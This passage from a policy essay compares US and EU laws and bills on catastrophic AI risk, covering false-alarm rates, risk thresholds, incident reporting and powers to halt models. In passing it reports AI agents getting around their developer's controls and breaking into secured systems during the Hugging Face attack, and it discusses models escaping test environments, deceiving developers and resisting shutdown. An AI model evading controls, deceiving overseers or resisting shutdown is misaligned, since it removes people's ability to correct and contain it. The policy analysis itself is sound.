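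Resilience policies require probability estimates too. Checking DNA orders costs money, and how thorough the checks should be depends partly on how likely an attack is. Aryeh Englander, commenting on AI Snake Oil, the blog that carried the essay, also objected that if nobody knows the risk, a policy should be reasonable whether the risk turns out to be high or negligible. The same uncertainty makes it hard to be confident in Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI would increase the danger.

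Another reader pointed out that officials need to know how far a policy would reduce the risk, but most forecasts give only the total, which is a difficulty for both sides. People might put the chance of a deadly asteroid impact near zero because they expect someone to deflect the asteroid, but that would not justify cancelling the deflection programme. Similarly, people who give a low forecast for AI risk may already be assuming that governments will act. Surveys would be more useful to a regulator if they asked for the probability of harm both with and without a particular policy.

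### How much evidence to demand

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that demanding strong evidence before any regulation can prevent that evidence from being produced. Developers hold most of the relevant information and choose what to publish, and some harms are easier to study than others. The paper recommends 15 measures that would produce information without limiting what developers may build, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

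Bommasani and colleagues (2025) give more weight to scientific evidence as a basis for policy in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, but they too want policy to help produce that evidence. They recommend testing before release and monitoring after it, more disclosure, and legal protection for outsiders who look for faults in good faith. The two papers therefore disagree less in practice than their titles suggest. Under Page's rule, both can be right, because a reporting duty that imposes little burden is justified at a much lower probability of harm than a ban on a useful model.

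The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts the state's governor convened, says that evidence should include theory, simulation and historical experience as well as observed injuries. It points out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without watching one explode.

Its historical cases include tobacco and energy. By the early 1950s researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer, and cigarette companies spent decades casting doubt on the link while their own scientists privately took it seriously. In the late 1970s and 1980s, Exxon's scientists projected global warming, and later researchers found most of those projections accurate. The company publicly stressed how uncertain the science was.

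Both cases are good arguments for requiring companies to disclose what they know. Tobacco is a weaker precedent for acting on forecasts, because smokers were already dying and researchers could count the deaths in population studies. The energy case is a closer precedent, since the company's models predicted damage that had mostly not yet occurred. But the warnings proved correct in both cases, and a government also needs to know how often warnings prove wrong.

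### Counting false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* consists mostly of cases in which governments ignored a warning and people or nature suffered. For the first volume, published in 2001, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of precaution that proved unnecessary, but found none suitable. The second volume addressed this gap with Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which examined 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation.

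They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had taken regulatory action and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning a probability of at least 67 per cent, that the suspected risk did not exist. Their list of cases breaks down as follows.

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
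| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms concerned saccharin, food irradiation, a maize disease and swine flu. Saccharin is a typical case. It caused bladder cancer in rats, so from 1977 American products containing it had to carry a warning. Scientists later found that the mechanism behind the cancer in rats does not seem to apply to people.

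The swine flu case involved a forecast of catastrophe. In January 1976 a new flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and experts meeting President Ford unanimously supported vaccinating the whole country. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme because of a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome. The disease had affected perhaps one vaccinated person in 100,000, and six of the first 107 patients had died.

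The alarm was false, but the decision may still have been reasonable. At that rate, vaccinating all 200 million Americans would have caused about 2,000 cases of the disease and 110 deaths. The flu pandemic of 1957 had killed about 70,000 Americans. If the vaccine could have halved the deaths in a similar pandemic, vaccination would be expected to prevent more deaths than it caused as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 1 in 300.

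One adviser suggested that officials make the vaccine but store it until the virus spread. This would have avoided nearly all the injuries. The programme's leaders thought distribution would take too long, and in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the main outbreaks. But the advisory committee's minutes record no real discussion of the idea. In a structured elicitation, each expert would have separately estimated how likely the epidemic was and how much harm a delay would cause, instead of voting in front of the president.

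### How the choice of cases changes the count

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, since they are "few and far between". Their count cannot establish this because they began with accusations of needless regulation, many from a handful of critics. Their result mainly shows that those critics often exaggerated. To find how often precaution is mistaken, researchers would have to start with all precautionary rules, including obscure ones that nobody attacked. Some mistaken rules may also go undetected, because companies have less reason to pay for studies that might clear a substance once it has been banned.

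The number of false alarms also depends on the burden of proof, because Hansen and Tickner left out unsettled cases. If all 32 of these turned out to be harmless and regulated, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36, or 41 per cent of the list. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the study for classing uncertain risks as real, for instance by treating deliberately cautious assumptions about exposure as measurements. Some entries are doubtful, such as the flavouring monosodium glutamate, which is listed as a real risk although the FDA considers it generally safe.

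The sociologist Allan Mazur examined warnings from 31 public controversies about technology from 1948 to 1971, which an earlier researcher had collected. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, a false-alarm rate of 42 per cent. This figure is very different from the other count but does not contradict it, because Mazur included warnings whether or not a government acted on them. Famous controversies are not a representative sample either. Mazur also found that warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were more often right than those from government agents or campaigners.

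The European agency's collection has the opposite bias, because its editors mostly chose disasters that followed a neglected warning. Almost any disaster looks predictable to someone who searches the archives afterwards. Such cases can show how officials ignored good evidence, but not how many similar warnings were not followed by harm.

A random sample of precautionary rules would give a much fairer estimate of the false-alarm rate for chemicals, foods and medicines. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, listed nearly 3,000 risks and drew 100 of them at random to compare how strictly Europe and the United States regulated. Researchers could sample precautionary rules the same way and check each one against later evidence. The rate for warnings about AI could still be quite different.

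## Early legal experience: statutes and bills aimed at catastrophic AI risk

Several legislatures have acted on warnings about an AI catastrophe without knowing how often such warnings prove right. The European Union did so in 2024. California followed in September 2025 with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the first American statute on catastrophic AI risk, which took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have copied much of it, and members of Congress have introduced a federal bill that would go further.

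### California's law and its copies

SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents to the state. If its revenue in the previous year was above $500 million, it must also publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it uses and how it protects the model's weights from theft. About every three months, the company must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the dangers from models it uses internally.

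None of these duties depends on evidence that a model is dangerous, but SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of safety. A large developer must follow its own framework and may not mislead the public about it, so it can reduce its obligations by writing a vaguer framework.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity". Amendments she signed in March 2026 bring the Act closer to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). A new office in the state's financial regulator can write detailed rules, so New York can adjust some requirements without passing another statute (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

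Illinois enacted its own version, SB 315, in July 2026. Its main addition is a mandatory yearly audit by an outside firm, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the audits start in 2028.

The EU's AI Act is broader and applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which includes foreseeable harm on a large scale to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to comply. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Most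 leading developers signed the code, but xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. The table compares it with the four laws.

| Law or bill | Size that triggers the main duties | Deadline for incident reports | Largest penalty | In force |
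|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million of yearly revenue | 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California's | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
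| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, though a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10²⁶ operations, plus $50 million of revenue and $1 billion of AI spending over three years | 72 hours | $10 million per violation per day for breaching an emergency order; $1 million per violation per day for breaching the reporting, audit and verification duties | Not enacted |

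A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue could be fined up to $600 million under the EU Act, but only $1 million for one violation of California's SB 53. Under SB 53, a start-up that trains a very large model before it has much revenue must report incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers. The FRONTIER Act would close this gap by extending penalties to any developer above the computing threshold.

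Computing power is easy to check but becomes a worse guide to danger as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take fewer than 10²⁵ in four years. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. California's approach is better because the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions in either direction.

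### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight
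- escape the control of its developer or user.

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the losses and the three kinds of behaviour as alternatives, but the statute requires both a loss and one of the three kinds of behaviour.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), as passed by the Senate, has the same definition. Davis Wright Tremaine says the Illinois definitions and thresholds closely track those of California and New York. The FRONTIER Act also uses 50 people and $1 billion. The thresholds match more because drafters copied them than because they calculated them independently. The number of people has changed before, as an earlier draft of SB 53 required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

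The two limits are fairly consistent when deaths are valued in dollars. If a statistical life is worth about $12 million, 50 deaths equal a loss of $600 million, and a loss of $1 billion equals about 83 deaths. The US Department of Transportation's 2024 value of $13.7 million gives similar results.

The limits are much less consistent for injuries. The same department values avoiding a "serious" injury, the third of six levels, at roughly a tenth of the value of a life. Fifty such injuries are equivalent to about $63 million, a sixteenth of the property limit. The limits also apply separately to casualties and property damage, so an attack that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property falls below both, even though it does the equivalent of $1.38 billion of harm. A legislature could fix this by setting one limit for the combined loss.

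The definition gives a size of loss but no probability, which is a larger omission. A developer that puts the chance of a deadly attack at one in 100,000 cannot tell from the statute whether that risk is "material". The wording is still stricter for developers than an earlier version of New York's bill, which the Future of Privacy Forum notes covered harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. A court could easily find a one-in-1,000 chance of a pandemic material, though few people would call it probable.

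### What a single-incident rule leaves out

In the earlier example of a chatbot with 50 million users, a 1 per cent rise in suicides would cause 70 deaths a year. That exceeds California's threshold of 50, but the deaths would occur separately rather than in a single incident. The chatbot would also have done none of the three things on California's list. The definition would exclude lost entry-level jobs and weaker public trust for the same reasons. It also excludes falls in the value of shares, so a model that caused a stock-market crash might destroy trillions of dollars without causing any loss that counts towards the damage threshold.

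Fraud is a less obvious exclusion. If criminals used a model to write messages that tricked a million people out of $2,000 each, the total loss would be $2 billion, but a court might treat it as a million incidents. Even if the court treated the campaign as one incident, California counts theft only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and here the criminals would be directing it. A ransomware gang that used a model to disable hospitals could fall outside the definition for the same reason. The FRONTIER Act would probably cover the gang, because it adds help with a "cyber weapon" to the list, provided the help is not publicly available.

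These exclusions are deliberate and partly sensible. A framework written to prevent a biological attack would be a poor way to manage loneliness, and a law that tried to cover every harm from AI might give developers no clear instructions. But a legislator should not count a law with these exclusions as progress on diffuse harm. The EU Act can reach some diffuse harm, since systemic risk includes damage to society and the code covers manipulation. However, its standard is vaguer than a threshold of 50 deaths, because a developer cannot easily tell when manipulation has become a significant risk to a whole society.

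### Reporting an incident that injured nobody

California requires a report when someone steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model, but only if the event causes death or bodily injury. It also requires a report when a catastrophic risk materialises, or when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Of these events, only deception can require a report before anyone is harmed.

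The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so the rule on loss of control would not require a report. The deception rule might, because the agents got around OpenAI's controls, but OpenAI could reply that the agents had exploited a technical weakness without deceiving anyone. California clearly would not require a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights unless someone was hurt, whereas the EU's code gives a developer five days to report it.

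The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) removes the injury requirement for both theft and loss of control. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident once it had enough facts to reasonably believe that one had occurred. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack first appeared in May, so this rule could have given officials about two months' warning if OpenAI had recognised the behaviour then. A developer that monitors its agents badly would still have nothing to report, because the deadline depends on what the developer knows.

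The bill does not define "loss of control". If agents get out of a test environment in 30 of a million runs, a developer might have to file 30 reports or none, depending on whether the escapes were harmless. Regulators should define the term before the first deadline, since too broad a definition would make the important reports hard to find.

The Commerce Department would have to review the reports, but the bill gives it no power to subpoena a developer's records after an incident. It could order a new outside assessment of the very largest companies. These powers are weaker than those of air crash investigators, but go further than the invited six-day inquiry that followed the Hugging Face attack.

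### Licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act's strictest continuous oversight would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would have access to internal records, staff and systems. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time. If it found an imminent danger of catastrophe, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

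Illinois's auditors mainly check whether a company has done what the law and its own framework require. The federal verifiers would also judge whether the framework is good enough. The bill's test is whether safeguards make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of the harm. A model that brings $20 billion of benefits a year and could cause a $1 trillion loss would pass if the yearly probability of that loss were below 2 per cent. For a biological attack, nobody can estimate the probability reliably enough to apply this test with confidence.

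The test also compares the wrong amounts. If the probability is 1 per cent, the expected loss is $10 billion, and the model passes. The developer could then refuse a $1 million safeguard that would halve the risk and so prevent $5 billion of expected harm. Under this test, a useful model would also need fewer safeguards than a less useful one with the same dangers. A better test would require any safeguard that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent.

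The developer would choose and pay its verifier, which could make the verifier lenient. To counter this, the bill sets rules on conflicts of interest, requires yearly reports on the market by Congress's auditors, and revokes a verifier's licence if models it approved prove inadequately protected. But it also protects verifiers from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. The threat of losing a licence would therefore have to be the main deterrent to careless verification, a role that liability plays in other professions.

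The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year after the first suitable verifier received its licence. Even if everyone met those deadlines, the requirement might not apply until about 18 months after the bill became law.

### Who could stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power covers development and internal use as well as release, so it could apply to an unreleased model like those in the Hugging Face attack. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years.

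The Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. It would last at most 45 days. During that time the developer could demand a hearing, where the government would have to justify the order with adequate evidence. A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made new ones. Courts could not review the provisional order until a final one had replaced it, except to hear constitutional claims. A developer could therefore lose about six weeks of sales before a judge considered whether the evidence was good enough.

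The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, so a model could meet this definition today even if the disaster itself might be years away. A court might instead read "imminent" to mean that the disaster is close. Congress should say which reading it intends, because the first would give the Secretary far more power.

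Anthropic has proposed a narrower power in a draft bill that it shared privately with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could halt a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington. It would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk above the same thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

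A judge would protect developers from an official acting on weak evidence or for political reasons. Anthropic would also benefit from that protection, which is a reason to examine the proposal carefully but not to dismiss it. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, and the Hugging Face attack lasted three days, so speed is less of a concern than it first seems. The harder problem may be persuading a judge that an unprecedented disaster is near. Congress could combine the two designs by letting the Secretary act at once but requiring a judge's approval within a few days.

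Both proposals would prevent other federal agencies from stopping a model on these grounds. The FRONTIER Act would also prevent the president from doing so. In June 2026 the government used export controls to cut off access to two Anthropic models. If the bill had been law and the reason had been an imminent catastrophe, the government would have had to use the new procedure instead.

### Voluntary promises, charters and bans

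The White House prefers to rely on existing agencies and voluntary commitments. The heads of six companies signed its accord in September 2026. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as mainly voluntary measures, including safety assessments by internal and external auditors, though it leaves room for later regulation. Voluntary rules can start quickly and change as developers learn, while a statute may lock in a poor definition for years. The FTC might also bring a deception case against a company that publicly promises an audit and doesn't carry it out. But nobody can make a company promise enough, and a company can withdraw a promise it finds expensive.

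Regulating particular uses is more promising for diffuse harm, since a regulator can test each product against its purpose. The FRONTIER Act would leave much of this work to the states, which could still regulate businesses that use AI and protect children from harmful systems. But it would bar states from imposing their own rules on developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of this clause. This division of labour would be sensible if the federal rules worked, but losing the state laws would be serious if Congress passed weak ones.

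Representative Pramila Jayapal would reverse the burden of proof. Her framework, which is not yet a bill, would require every AI company to have a public charter, as national banks do. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that a company worth at least $1 billion would need Congress's approval, while a smaller one would apply to a new federal authority. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years. High-risk systems would have to be proven safe in government testing facilities before release, and inspectors could order a shutdown.

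The charter would also address some diffuse harms, for example by barring companies from forcing employees to train their own replacements or from using certain data about people's health and movements. But Congress is badly suited to deciding whether individual companies may operate, because large ones could lobby for approval while their rivals lobbied against it. The framework also doesn't define an "AI company". Under a loose definition, a bank that built its own fraud detector might need a charter, even though a bank regulator already supervises it.

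A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would bar the release of "superintelligence" and pause advanced AI development until a new agency existed to protect the public. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of the bill's criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down.

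The best argument for a ban is that a disaster might come without any useful warning, so a law that responds to incidents would act too late. In AP's report, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared the companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette. But it is hard to decide what to ban. OpenAI's agents have already entered secured systems without permission, so a ban on any system that met one criterion might cover existing models that also do useful work. If a system had to meet every criterion, it might already be dangerous by the time the ban applied. An American ban would also leave developers in other countries free to continue unless their governments agreed to similar rules.

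### Does the government have to prove harm?

These laws require large developers to disclose their plans whether or not anyone has been hurt, but California and Illinois still tie most incident reports to an injury. The powers to stop a model vary widely, and most would not require an injury.

| Law or proposal | Who could stop a model | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (planned by Representative Ted Lieu) | Secretary of Homeland Security | The system has caused a catastrophic incident |
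| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge | A near-term risk of catastrophe |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk |
| EU AI Act (in force) | European Commission, which can fine a developer that refuses | The restriction is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Jayapal's charter | A federal authority | The developer has not shown that a high-risk system is safe |
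| Sanders and Casar's ban | Congress, in advance | The system meets the definition of superintelligence |

Lieu's proposal, as Crowell & Moring describe it, is the only one that requires a disaster before it applies. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft require evidence about the danger of a particular model, which is a much lower bar than an injury but a much higher one than a count of computing operations. This difference is reasonable because a disclosure duty takes some of a developer's staff time, while an order to stop may cost the developer billions of dollars and deprive users of a valuable service.

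### Precedents among existing agencies

*AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports a search of all US federal agencies for useful comparisons to AI regulation. The researchers scored agencies on five measures: the number of restrictions in their rules, the share of staff with doctorates, their fines against large companies, how often their rules mention assessing risk, and how often their rules mention assessing uncertainty. The Environmental Protection Agency came first, with nearly twice the combined score of the Federal Reserve in second place. Other financial regulators, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the office that licenses commercial rocket launches also scored highly.

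Word counts are a crude way to compare agencies. The FDA scored zero for assessing uncertainty, although two of the five experts interviewed for the study thought it handled uncertainty particularly well. Among individual regulations, rules on growing hemp and sounding train horns ranked near the top. Anderson-Samways and colleagues seem right to present the results only as a way to choose cases for closer study.

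They also tried to measure attention to rare but very large disasters and discarded the results as unreliable. Two of the five experts thought no American agency explicitly tries to guard against such risks, though others named the EPA, the NRC and the Department of Homeland Security. The catastrophic-risk bills therefore have no well-established model to copy, but parts of them resemble existing programmes.

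SB 53 resembles EPA's rules on chemical accidents more than its rules on pollution. A plant that keeps more than 2,500 pounds of chlorine must plan for a worst-case release, even if it has never had a leak. The amount of chlorine triggers the duty, as the amount of computing power does under SB 53. But EPA knows how chlorine spreads and how much of it is lethal, so its officials can check the plan against physical measurements. Officials have much less to check an AI developer's framework against.

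State disclosure rules also resemble those of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which requires companies to tell investors about risks but doesn't decide whether the companies are good investments. Such rules work best when readers can act on what they learn. An investor can sell shares in a company with alarming accounts, but a person who might die in an AI-enabled pandemic can't opt out of the risks a developer creates.

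Rocket launch regulation is a precedent for setting a numerical risk limit in advance. The launch regulator generally limits expected public casualties to one per 10,000 launches. If an AI regulator applied the same limit to a model that could kill a million people, the probability of that disaster would have to be below one in 10 billion. No test could confirm a probability that low. Engineers can calculate where pieces of a failed rocket will land much more accurately than anyone can predict who will misuse a model.

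### What the first year can show

California's law has been in force for less than a year, and the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect. The EU has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. If catastrophes occurred at random, a year without one would rule out only average rates above about three a year. So the absence of a disaster is almost no evidence that these laws work, and a disaster next month would not by itself show that they had failed.

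In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards it had promised in its framework for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods. SB 53 gave outsiders a written promise to compare with OpenAI's conduct. The law's weakness is that OpenAI wrote the promise itself, and only the state's attorney general can take a violation to court.

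California must publish summaries of incident reports starting in January 2027. The summaries will combine the reports and omit names, so readers may not be able to compare developers. A low total would also be hard to interpret because the injury requirement excludes many near misses. More useful early evidence would be whether developers report on time, auditors find problems that companies had missed, and companies then fix them.

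### Congress after the elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they won at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and have a 56–44 majority in the Senate. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. President Trump has opposed measures that he thinks would hold the industry back, and if he vetoed a bill, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override him.

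The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. If it does not pass before the present Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Trahan is already rewriting the bill, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, require more incident reports, and add disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Keeping stricter state laws would reduce the harm if the federal standard proved too weak, but it would also remove one of the main reasons companies and many Republicans have to support the bill.

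AP reported on 4 December that Congress had not agreed on what a law should contain or whether it should override state laws. Incident reporting and independent evaluation are among the leading proposals, and the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both include versions of them. These proposals may have a better chance of passing than a ban or a charter system, because supporters can agree that better information is needed even if they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.
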